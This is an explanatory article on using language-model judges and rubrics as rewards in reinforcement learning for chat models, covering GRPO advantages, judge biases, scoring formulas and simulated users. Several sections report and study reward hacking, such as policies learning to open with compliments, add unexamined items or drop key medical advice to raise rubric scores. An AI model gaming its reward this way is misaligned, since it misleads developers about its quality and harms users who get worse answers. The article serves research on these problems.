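# Language-model judges as reward signals in training dialogue systems, and their biases

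## Why chat models are trained against a judge

A chat model is a language model that answers people in conversation. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Its developers then train it to imitate example conversations. After that, they usually turn to reinforcement learning, in which the model, called the policy, writes replies, and a score for each reply determines whether similar replies become more or less likely. When no simple program can score a reply, the score often comes from a second language model, the judge, which gives scores or verdicts on aspects such as accuracy, relevance, empathy and style.

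In each round of this training, the policy writes several different replies to the same prompt, which it can do because a language model picks its words with some randomness. Each reply receives a numerical reward. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the well-rewarded replies a little more probable and the poorly rewarded ones a little less. None of this happens while a user is chatting. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the example of a maths problem that a model attempts eight times. If all eight attempts fail, the model has no success to imitate, and if all eight succeed, it has no failure to move away from. The policy learns from the differences between its own replies, so what it learns depends heavily on the source of the rewards.

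### Three sources of reward

Chat models first got their rewards from a reward model, which learns from human preferences to give a reply a single score, without written criteria. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors who, among other tasks, ranked alternative replies to the same prompt. They used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model to predict which reply a labeller would prefer, then trained GPT-3 to raise that predicted score. Labellers preferred replies from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But a reward model gives no reasons for its scores, and it contains no text that anyone could read or amend. It may have learned to recognise quality from the rankings, or only features that tend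 to accompany quality. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists reply length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the things such models pick up.

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check, such as a unit test for a piece of code or a comparison with the known answer to an arithmetic problem. It needs no human labels, takes very little compute, and does not depend on how appealingly the reply is worded. It can be used only for tasks where someone can write such a check.

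The third source is a judge with written criteria. It receives the prompt, the reply and a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually weighted. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) has the judge rate the reply from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) by how well it satisfies the rubric, and return only that number. Gunjal and colleagues point out that, in theory, a verifiable reward is the smallest possible rubric, with one criterion ("the answer is correct") and a program to check it. In practice, a rubric judge differs greatly from such a program, because a language model reads the whole reply, including its tone and padding, before it produces a number.

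### Why conversation seldom admits a fixed check

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange that shows the limits of fixed checks. The user first asks a multiple-choice question about what happens to the money supply when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, which a program can mark. The user then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. One model repeats three times that the money supply goes up, while the other explains the effect on interest rates, inflation and employment. Most readers would pick the second reply at once, but no answer key could have listed it in advance, because a hundred good replies might not share a sentence. Zheng and colleagues consider it extremely hard to devise a rule-based program to mark such questions, and they call the older measures of word overlap with a reference answer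 ineffective.

The problem is worse in conversation, because a good reply depends on who is asking. A nurse asking about chest pain needs a different reply from a frightened man at home, even when the facts are the same. A program can check some features of a reply, such as whether it is in the right language or mentions the emergency number, but a reply can pass these checks and still be bad.

People can judge such replies, but it takes time and money. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put the cost of a preference label at $0.67 from a human and $0.06 from an AI. The gap has since widened: Lambert's continually revised textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives 2026 figures of $1 or more for a human label, sometimes above $10, and less than a cent for one from a model such as GPT-4o.

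Reinforcement learning also needs its labels immediately, because the replies do not exist until the policy writes them. Liu and colleagues had 6,400 replies scored in one small training run of 100 steps. GPT-4o-mini took about a second to score each batch of 64, or less than two minutes for the whole run, and no team of annotators could work that fast between training steps. The scoring cost $0.99 with GPT-4o-mini and $18.42 with the larger GPT-4o, while human labels at a dollar each would have cost $6,400.

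Developers who host the judge themselves need more hardware and longer training runs. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a judge with 117 billion parameters lengthened training by about a third, from 8.8 hours to 11.7. It also raised the number of graphics processors from four to five, so total processor time rose by two-thirds. The added expense is still modest compared with paying human raters.

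### From a constitution to rubrics

AI grading entered chat training on a large scale with Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant using about ten principles written in plain English and no human labels for harm. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own replies according to randomly drawn principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produced pairs of replies to harmful requests, and a language model chose the better reply in each pair according to a principle. The researchers combined these choices with human labels for helpfulness to train a preference model, another name for a reward model. The policy's reward came from this preference model rather than directly from the AI's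 choices.

Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant to ones trained on human labels for harmfulness. Bai and colleagues also wanted to save time when revising the training objective. A reward model costs little to run once it is trained, but the human labels it learns from are expensive, and developers need new ones whenever they change their minds about what they want. With written principles, they only need to rewrite the relevant principle.

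In 2023, language-model judges also came into wide use for evaluating finished models. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the replies of chat models and checked its choices against about 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The study also found several biases, including a preference for longer answers and for whichever answer came first. GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to maths questions that it could solve when asked separately. Such a judge was still useful for ranking chatbots. A verdict in an evaluation is used once and does not change the model under test, whereas each verdict in training changes the model that will write the next reply.

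Lambert dates the wider use of AI feedback in reinforcement learning to late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted to extend the success of verifiable rewards beyond mathematics and code. In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues published a method that used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with a separate rubric written by a strong model for each prompt. The model being trained generated 16 replies to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them against that prompt's rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the change since 2022 as one of conditioning, from a constitution that applies to every prompt to a rubric specific to each one.

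The rubrics helped, but barely more than giving the judge a reference answer. On a 1,000-item portion of HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, the best rubric-trained policy scored 0.319, against 0.316 for a policy whose judge was given a reference answer but no rubric, and 0.249 for one whose judge only gave marks out of ten. GPT-4o-mini also graded the benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect a fit to how that model grades. The training prompts were medical and scientific questions, so this is indirect evidence about ordinary conversation.

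### How a reward changes the policy

Most work in this area trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The method that Ouyang and colleagues used, PPO, needs a further network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of a group of replies to the same prompt. Each reply then gets an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's mean, in standard deviations of the group:

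Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s, where s = √[ Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̄)² / (G − 1) ]

Here G is the number of replies in the group, rᵢ is the reward of reply i, r̄ is the group's mean reward, and s is the sample standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the reply more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger magnitude strengthens the effect. In the basic version, every token (word or word fragment) of a reply has the same advantage, so training reinforces a flattering first sentence as strongly as the correct answer that follows it.

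Papers define s differently. *DeepSeekMath* writes only "std", Bay and Yearick divide by G, and *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) divides by G − 1. With eight replies, using G − 1 instead of G makes all the advantages about 6% smaller but does not change their order.

Adding the same amount to every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages, so a judge that scores all replies too high by the same amount does no harm. But dividing by s magnifies small differences. Suppose four replies earn 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 because only the last is correct. The advantages are −0.5 for the first three and +1.5 for the last. If four equally good replies instead earn 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72 because the judge slightly favours the bulleted list in the last one, the advantages are the same, and the policy gets the same push towards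 the bulleted list as it got towards the correct answer.

If all the rewards are equal, s is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) does, so every advantage is zero. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick prove that the update is strongest when the group splits evenly. With one correct reply in eight, the multiplier on the update is about two-thirds of that maximum. On a large collection of maths problems, they put the share of groups of eight that are all right or all wrong at 44%. A judge that grades in fine steps will seldom give eight identical scores, so far fewer groups drop out, and groups whose replies do not differ in any way that matters can still affect the update.

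### What the judge's score is made of

Training maximises a score called the proxy reward, which stands in for the intended quality. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while that quality stagnates or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward also scores well on new prompts, by the same faulty measure. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained one reward model on each half, and used only one of the models as the reward. After about 150,000 training samples, the score from that model kept rising, but the gains no longer carried over to the other model's score.

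Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who plant known flaws in a judge to study what a policy does with them, write the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The error in a judge's score consists of bias, which varies with some feature of the reply, such as its length or an opening compliment, and random noise. A policy is hacking its reward when the average bias in its scores rises but the average true quality of its replies does not.

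Over a training run, a judge's random errors mostly cancel, while the effects of its biases build up. Suppose a judge scores replies from 0 to 1 with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2, and adds 0.05 to any reply that opens with a compliment. Between two equally good replies, the effect is barely noticeable, since the one with the compliment wins about 57 times in 100 instead of 50. But over 6,400 replies, half of them with a compliment, the difference between the average scores with and without one is uncertain by only about 0.005, a tenth of the bonus. During training, the random errors on similar replies push the policy in different directions and roughly cancel, while the bonus always pushes it toward compliments. More of its replies then open with a compliment, until whole groups do. At that point the bonus is common to the group and drops out of the advantage, but the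 policy keeps opening with compliments.

Noise in the judge's scores slows learning because it enlarges s, which shrinks the advantages that real differences in quality would produce. A judge that gives the same reply the same wrong score every time still adds noise, provided its errors follow no pattern that the policy could learn.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI feedback is less noisy but more biased. If that is right, the cheaper AI labels contain the kind of error that training does not average out. The results of Liu and colleagues give this some support. They trained the same small policy five times, with the same rubrics but a different judge each time, and its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339. The best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst. Differences in noise could explain part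 of the spread, and so could chance, since the study reports repeated training runs only for its science benchmark.

Some of the judges' disagreement followed a pattern, though. In further runs, Liu and colleagues paired GPT-4o-mini with a DeepSeek model. Among the quarter of replies on which the two differed most, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating 99.6% of the time. Uniform leniency would cancel out when the advantage is computed, but GPT-4o-mini's leniency varied between replies. For a reply that picked the right answer but left out part of the explanation, GPT-4o-mini gave 4.00 out of 5 and the DeepSeek model gave 2.63. Another reply argued that doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, although the rubric required it to state the opposite. GPT-4o-mini gave that reply 4.99 and the DeepSeek model gave it 1.96.

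## How a judge's verdicts on one reply become a reward

A bare rating such as 4.99 doesn't show where the judge went wrong. Many developers therefore ask the judge for a verdict on each criterion and use a formula to combine the verdicts into a reward. For the same verdicts, the choice of formula can determine whether training reinforces or discourages the reply.

### What goes into a judge call

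A judge call contains the conversation, the reply, the rubric and instructions on how to grade. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) put all the criteria for a prompt into one call. For each criterion, the judge writes an explanation and then "true" or "false", in a fixed format so the training program can extract the verdicts.

Much of the judge's instruction text covers cases that are easy to get wrong. If a criterion has several parts, the reply must meet all of them. If a criterion lists examples after "such as", the reply needs only one of them, so a reply that suggests only LED bulbs still counts as suggesting ways to save electricity. For an undesirable criterion, such as "is overly verbose", the judge must say whether the fault is present, so a concise reply should get "false". If the judge instead answers whether the reply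 is good, the penalty is reversed.

Some judges are also given material that the policy does not see. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, generated questions and rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The policy answers from the question alone, while the judge also reads the source passage. The judge awards points on each criterion and adds a short justification. If the program cannot parse the judge's output, the reply gets zero. Giving a judge the right answer carries a risk. In tests on questions about images, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, found that a grading model with access to the right answer more often credited replies that never gave a final answer.

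### Scores, verdicts and choices

The simplest output is a holistic score, like the 1-to-5 rating that Liu and colleagues used. It takes one short call, and the judge can weigh the good and bad points of a reply together. But nobody can tell from a 3 whether the reply contained an error or just sounded cold. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gets more detail by having the judge give a reason and a score from 1 to 5 for each criterion.

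Yes/no verdicts are more common in this work. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has the judge write a single word, True or False, for each criterion. Other developers ask for an explanation first. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation can affect the verdict only if it comes before it. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges' individual verdicts on whether replies followed instructions, and found that writing out the reasoning made the verdicts more accurate.

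Bhattarai and colleagues give a statistical argument for scoring each criterion separately. If the judge's random errors on different criteria are independent, they partly cancel in the total. With ten equally weighted criteria, the error in the reward has a tenth of the variance of the error in one verdict. With unequal weights, the effective number of criteria is (Σw)² / Σw², so a rubric with weights of 5, 3, 2 and 4 counts as about 3.6 criteria. The argument does not apply to errors shared across criteria.

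Yes/no verdicts also discard information about how strongly the judge favours one answer. A program can recover this from the probabilities the judge assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, compared this finer score with plain verdicts on groups of replies whose correct order they knew. With Mistral-7B as the judge, averaging the finer scores put 75% of the groups in exactly the right order, while counting "Yes" verdicts did so for only 31%, because counts produce many ties. With the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 85% and 63%.

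A pairwise judge reads two replies and picks the better one. It doesn't need a consistent scale, but it also doesn't score either reply, so the training program has to compute a score, for instance from the share of comparisons that a reply wins within its group. Comparing every pair in a group of eight replies takes 28 calls to the judge, while pointwise judging, which scores each reply on its own, takes eight.

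Pairwise judges also have a position bias. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Llama3-8B on 76%. Newer models have the problem too. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which tests judges on machine-written summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 of them, and whichever came first in both orders on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on 142 pairs and favoured the second position much less strongly.

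The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the two replies are close in quality. This is a problem in training, where the two replies are often similar because they come from the same policy and answer the same prompt.

Judging every pair in both orders removes most of the order bias but doubles the calls, to 56 for a group of eight. Picking the order at random avoids the extra calls and turns the bias into noise, which training largely averages out. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this method and reports that changing the order moved one 7-billion-parameter judge's benchmark result by 46 points.

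Pointwise judging doesn't fully avoid order bias, because the rubric itself has an order. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), rearranging the rubric changed which reply scored highest in 21–38% of cases with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the comparison.

### One call for all criteria, or one call each

A judge that reads the whole rubric at once may let its verdict on one criterion affect the next. Psychologists call this a halo effect in human raters, who tend to give an essay's argument a higher mark when they like its style. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this effect as a reason to judge one criterion at a time. The effect makes errors on different criteria rise and fall together, so they are less likely to cancel out in the total.

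*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures how much verdicts change when a judge assesses criteria together in one call rather than separately. On HealthBench conversations, with up to ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 89% of the criteria. One changed verdict is enough to alter a reply's reward, and only 36% of the conversations kept all their verdicts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 73% and 8%. Chance variation explains little of this, since repeating a call with a different random seed left at least 98% of the verdicts unchanged.

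Verdicts can change without becoming less accurate. Pan and colleagues found that judging criteria separately was more accurate for instruction-following, but when Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with medical experts, grading each criterion alone changed the agreement by less than 1.5 percentage points. Their judges were mostly stronger models, and if the other criteria sway close decisions in both directions, many verdicts can change with little effect on accuracy. One-sided changes are more worrying for training, such as when a judge gives a warm reply the benefit of the doubt on its facts.

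Judging each criterion in a separate call also takes longer. Bhattarai and colleagues had 2,048 replies to score at every training step, with five to ten criteria each. Even with one call per reply, judging took up most of the training time. One call per criterion would have required about 10,000 to 20,000 calls per step. Separate calls are practical for smaller projects. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that is called once per criterion and returns a yes/no verdict with a short justification.

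### The weighted sum

The usual formula gives credit for desired criteria that the reply meets and for undesired ones that it avoids. Mahmoud and colleagues write it as follows, in slightly different notation:

R = [ Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|

wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that it holds and 0 if not. The sum Σ₊ runs over the desired criteria, which have positive weights, and Σ₋ over the undesired ones, which have negative weights. The result lies between 0 and 1.

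Suppose a user with a cold asks whether antibiotics would help. The rubric has four criteria: the reply says that antibiotics do not act on viruses (weight 5), names warning signs that call for a doctor (3), acknowledges the user's discomfort (2), and contains a false claim (−4). The absolute weights add up to 14. The policy writes four replies:

- Reply A is correct and names the warning signs, but is rather brusque.
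- Reply B is correct and kind, but leaves out the warning signs.
- Reply C is kind and covers everything, but also claims that green mucus proves a bacterial infection, which is false.
- Reply D sympathises and recommends leftover antibiotics to shorten the cold.

| Reply | Points out of 14 | Advantage | Points if the judge misses C's false claim | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 | 0.71 | 12 | 0.42 |
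| B | 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 | 0.49 | 11 | 0.24 |
| C | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 | 0.27 | 14 | 0.80 |
| D | 2 | −1.48 | 2 | −1.46 |

If the judge misses the false claim about green mucus, C gets full marks, and training reinforces C, including that claim, more strongly than any other reply in the group. The same mistake reduces the advantages of A and B by about half, although the judge graded both correctly.

Even when every verdict is correct, C has a positive advantage because D's very low score lowers the group's mean to 8.75 points, below C's score. GRPO therefore makes C somewhat more likely, even though it contains a false medical claim.

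An empty reply contains no false claim, so the formula also gives it 4 of the 14 points, twice as many as D. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a version that gives an empty reply no points. It subtracts the weights of any faults, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A, B and C then score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and D's −0.2 becomes 0. Without the limits, the two versions would give identical advantages, because their scores within a group would differ only by a constant and a scale factor.

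A criterion's influence on the policy can differ from its weight in the rubric. Fan and colleagues show that this influence is the weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average score for replies that meet the criterion and its average score for replies that do not. With yes/no verdicts and a perfect judge, the gap is 1. With Mistral-7B, it averaged 0.71 and varied considerably between criteria. If the judge in the antibiotics example catches only half of all false claims but always recognises sympathy, the false-claim criterion has an effective weight of 2, the same as acknowledging discomfort. Criteria that are hard to check therefore lose influence, and facts are usually harder to check than sympathy.

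### Vetoes and all-or-nothing groups

When the reward is a weighted sum of verdicts, a reply can offset a failure on any criterion by doing well on others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures these trade-offs by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changes. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy that drops the key advice and mentions one more item therefore receives a higher reward.

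A veto rules out this kind of trade. In the system that Huang and colleagues describe, failure on a critical criterion can cancel the credit from all the others. If a false claim cancels all credit in the antibiotics example, the replies earn 12, 11, 0 and 0 points, and the advantages become 0.94, 0.79, −0.86 and −0.86. Training now discourages C, but exactly as much as D, although C has one wrong sentence and D gives harmful advice. The policy therefore gets no extra reward for moving from D to C. The veto also makes the judge's accuracy matter more. If the judge misses C's false claim but catches D's, C's advantage rises from −0.86 to 0.75, whereas under the weighted sum it rose from 0.27 to 0.80.

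A milder version applies the all-or-nothing rule to parts of the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts each checklist into two to five groups by phase of the task, such as ruling out an emergency, choosing tests and deciding what to do next. A group earns its points only if the reply meets all its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, a sentence naming something that voids the group's points, such as delaying urgent care.

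The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with several rules for combining the criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then judged the trained models on criteria written by doctors and not used in training. The untrained model scored 54.1. Training with the weighted sum lowered the score to 26.0, although the model met more of the detailed rubric criteria than before. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them gave 34.9, and rewriting each group as one description with a failure clause gave 36.8. Halving the permitted length of replies (27.1) or changing the weights (25.3) made little difference.

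The rule for combining criteria accounts for much of the damage in this experiment, but far from all of it, because every trained policy remained well below the untrained model. The failure clauses added only 2.3 points, less than the variation between training runs. Separate verdicts weren't necessary for the result either, since the policy reached 36.7, practically the same as with the rewritten groups, when the judge read the original checklist as a whole and returned a single score. This supports holistic scoring, at least in medicine, despite the statistical argument for splitting the score. On science questions, the rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points, while holistic scoring and word-for-word grouping each recovered at most 3.2.

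The drawback of all-or-nothing rules is that they produce ties. When the study merged everything into a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of replies received identical rewards and dropped out of the update. The merged version did as well on the doctors' criteria but met slightly fewer of the detailed ones.

### Saturation and interactions between criteria

Saturation limits how much a reply can gain on any one criterion. Huang and colleagues use functions that flatten out above a threshold, so going from poor to decent raises the reward more than going from good to superb. If a judge scores empathy from 1 to 5, for example, the program might give no further credit above 4. Once a reply reaches that score, adding a third sympathetic sentence doesn't raise the reward, but correcting a fact still can. A yes/no criterion already saturates, since a reply gets no extra credit for acknowledging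 the user's discomfort more than once. The drawback is that above the threshold the reward no longer distinguishes a good reply from an excellent one.

Fan and colleagues tested a related rule on scores that measure how strongly the judge leans toward "Yes" or "No". They pool the scores that a group of replies received on all criteria, split them into a low and a high cluster, and take the median of each cluster. Any score outside the range between the two medians is clipped to the nearer median. This prevents one extremely confident verdict from outweighing several moderate ones. They trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with 31 or 32 criteria each, running every version three times. On the benchmark WritingBench, which scores from 10 to 100, the model improved from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw scores and to 52.2 with clipped ones. Since only the clipping differed, this is good evidence that extreme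 scores had been hindering training, though only for one small model and one kind of task.

Interactions make the value of one criterion depend on another. In the antibiotics example, the two points for acknowledging discomfort could count only if the reply also says that antibiotics do not act on viruses. D would then drop from 2 points to 0, and the other three scores would stay the same. Huang and colleagues include such pairwise terms in their system, both for criteria that reinforce each other and for criteria that conflict. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of dependencies for each prompt's rubric, so that a reply gets no credit for a step if it has missed that step's prerequisite.

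Someone has to specify the dependencies between criteria, or a model has to infer them. Ten criteria form 45 pairs, and if every prompt has its own rubric, this work has to be repeated for each prompt. A wrong verdict on a prerequisite also removes credit that the reply earned on other criteria.

### Treating each aspect separately

When the criteria fall into broad aspects such as accuracy and tone, an aspect whose scores vary widely within a group of replies will dominate the combined reward over one whose scores are close together. One remedy is to normalise each aspect's scores within the group before combining them. Yu and colleagues similarly spread out scores that are close together on individual criteria, with a safeguard against giving full credit when every reply has failed.

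Calculating a separate advantage for each aspect of a rubric and adding them up can undo the rubric's weights. The antibiotics rubric can be split into accuracy (the criteria on viruses and false claims), warning signs and kindness. C gets −0.18 for accuracy, 0.87 for warning signs and 0.50 for kindness. Its total of 1.19 is the highest in the group, ahead of B with 0.39, A with 0.13 and D with −1.71. The judge has made no mistake, but C ranks first despite its false claim because kindness now counts as much as accuracy. Multiplying the advantages by the aspects' total weights of 9, 3 and 2 before adding them restores the order A, B, C, D.

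Normalising also magnifies noise where the real differences are small. Fan and colleagues found a similar effect when they tried to give every criterion its intended influence. They used the true labels to rescale the scores so that the gap between met and unmet was the same for each criterion. The share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75% to 70%, because dividing by a small gap enlarged the errors on the criteria that the judge could barely assess.

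Another approach avoids adding the aspects up. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, divide the HealthBench criteria into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. Only one of these aspects determines the reward in each pass through the training data. When accuracy determines the reward, thoroughness cannot make up for errors.

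With Qwen3-32B as the judge, alternation scored higher than the weighted sum for all four sizes of policy, by 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 4-billion-parameter policy, for example, scored 0.716 with alternation and 0.690 with the weighted sum. These scores, averaged over five training runs, measure how well the policy meets rubric criteria on new prompts. In the medical experiment above, this kind of score rose while the doctors' criteria showed a decline.

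Lan and colleagues attribute the gain from alternating between aspects to a wider spread of rewards. Averaging over aspects evens out differences between replies, and within a group the weighted sum had a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for single aspects. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a smaller spread does not by itself weaken the update. Averaging would weaken it only if it reduced the judge's noise less than the real differences between replies, and averaging over more aspects reduces noise too. The experiment shows that alternation helped but does not establish why.

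While the policy trains on one aspect, nothing protects the others. If kindness alone determined the reward in the antibiotics example, A would get an advantage of −1.5 and the other three replies 0.5 each, including the one that recommends leftover antibiotics. Later stages have to repair any damage to accuracy, so the order of the stages matters. Lan and colleagues choose each stage by training briefly on each of the five aspects, then training with all the data on whichever gave the best result. Using 30% of the data for these trials raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's score to 0.746, from an average of 0.712 for random orders. The search chose each aspect three times in fifteen stages, so the improvement came from the order alone. Because the five trials run in parallel, training took about 58 hours instead of 44, but they added one and a half times the original processor time.

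## Scoring whole conversations

A judge can score a reply against a rubric as soon as the policy has written it, but some of the reply's effects appear only later in the conversation. For example, a user who has fallen out with his brother may give a one-word answer to a gentle question, then explain the quarrel three turns later. Sensible advice in the second turn may make him stop talking in the third. A judge that reads only the reply has to predict these effects.

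Scoring whole conversations during training requires someone to answer the policy. Recorded conversations are of limited use because the person in the recording was answering a different reply, and real people could not keep up with a training run. Developers therefore use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person with a certain character and problem. Much of this work concerns emotional support, where the policy talks to someone who is upset.

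### Which reply deserves the credit

Suppose the policy holds four ten-turn conversations with the same simulated user, and one ends much better than the rest. If the only score comes at the end, GRPO gives every reply in that conversation the same positive advantage, including a clumsy one in the second turn that the user overlooked. Over many conversations, clumsy replies will appear more often in low-scoring conversations, so the signal is right on average. But it is weak because each reply's effect is mixed with those of nine others.

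A score after every turn shows where the conversation improved, but it favours replies with an immediate benefit, such as a compliment, over those that help later, such as a difficult question. Scores for individual turns are also harder to compare. GRPO compares replies to the same prompt, but the four conversations diverge after the first turn, so the policy's later replies answer different messages. Sampling four replies at every turn and continuing the conversation from each would make the comparison fair again, but ten turns would require more than a million conversations.

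Some faults exist only between turns, so a judge that reads each reply alone cannot detect them. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) labelled supporters' sentences by tactic, such as validating feelings, asking a question or giving advice. Chat models repeated a tactic in the next turn 50–56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters. The humans and the models were in different conversations, which may explain some of the gap. But users were less willing to return to supporters that repeated themselves more (a correlation of −0.29). Zhan and colleagues then rewarded a policy both for a judge's empathy score and for changing tactics between turns. In a 4-billion-parameter model, this cut repetition by 26%, and judged empathy also rose.

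### Scoring the next reply in a written dialogue

*Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) avoids the credit problem by scoring single replies within finished dialogues. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 22,000 dialogues, playing both the supporter and users based on 671 anonymised profiles from an online personality forum. In training, the policy reads a dialogue up to a certain point and writes eight candidate continuations, each consisting of a summary of the user's situation, reasoning, a label for the user's emotion, and the reply.

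The reward has three equal parts. The first depends on whether the candidate keeps to the four-part format, and the second on whether its emotion label matches the one in the data. The third comes from a judge that rates the reply for relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency of persona, and safety. If these five criteria count equally, each is worth a fifteenth of the reward, so matching the emotion label counts five times as much as safety. The format part stops mattering once all the candidates in a group follow the format.

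Before reinforcement learning, the policy imitated the easier dialogues, and this step produced most of the improvement. With Qwen2.5-7B, imitation raised emotion-label accuracy from 9.5% to 66.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 66.5%. GPT-5-mini, used as an outside judge, rated the model's empathy at 2.59 at the start, 3.74 after imitation and 3.79 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning helped most with persona consistency, which rose from 4.39 to 4.64.

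Three psychology experts compared replies in 160 test cases and preferred Kardia-R1 to GPT-4o and to a specialised counselling model, especially for empathy and relevance. They did not compare Kardia-R1 with the version trained by imitation alone, so their preference supports the training recipe as a whole. The only evidence for the reward itself comes from the judge.

### One score at the end

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy talk to a live simulated user, whose mood at the end of the conversation is the entire reward. The simulator comes from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which introduced it to test chat models. Each simulated user has a persona, a background event, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting to vent without getting advice. It also has its own rules for reacting to different kinds of reply.

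After each reply, the simulator reasons about how the character would feel, writes down the character's thoughts and adjusts a mood score between 0 and 100. It then writes the next message to fit the new mood. The conversation ends when the character reaches the emotional goal, when the mood score falls to zero, or after ten turns. The reward is the final mood score divided by 100.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 500 scenarios, with DeepSeek-V3 playing the user in both training and testing. The best version used PPO and wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Its average final mood score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended with a mood below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. In everyday chat, which was not part of training, the score rose from 37.8 to 62.1.

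Wang and colleagues call this reward verifiable because each change of mood follows from written reasoning. But the number is a language model's estimate of how an invented person would feel, so it is not verifiable in the way a unit test is. In the simulator's best-known validation, its mood scores had a correlation of 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the relationship between counsellor and client. Those ratings also came from a language model, not from clients. DeepSeek-V3 played the users and then rated the thoughts it had written for them, so the correlation shows only that its mood scores are consistent with those thoughts.

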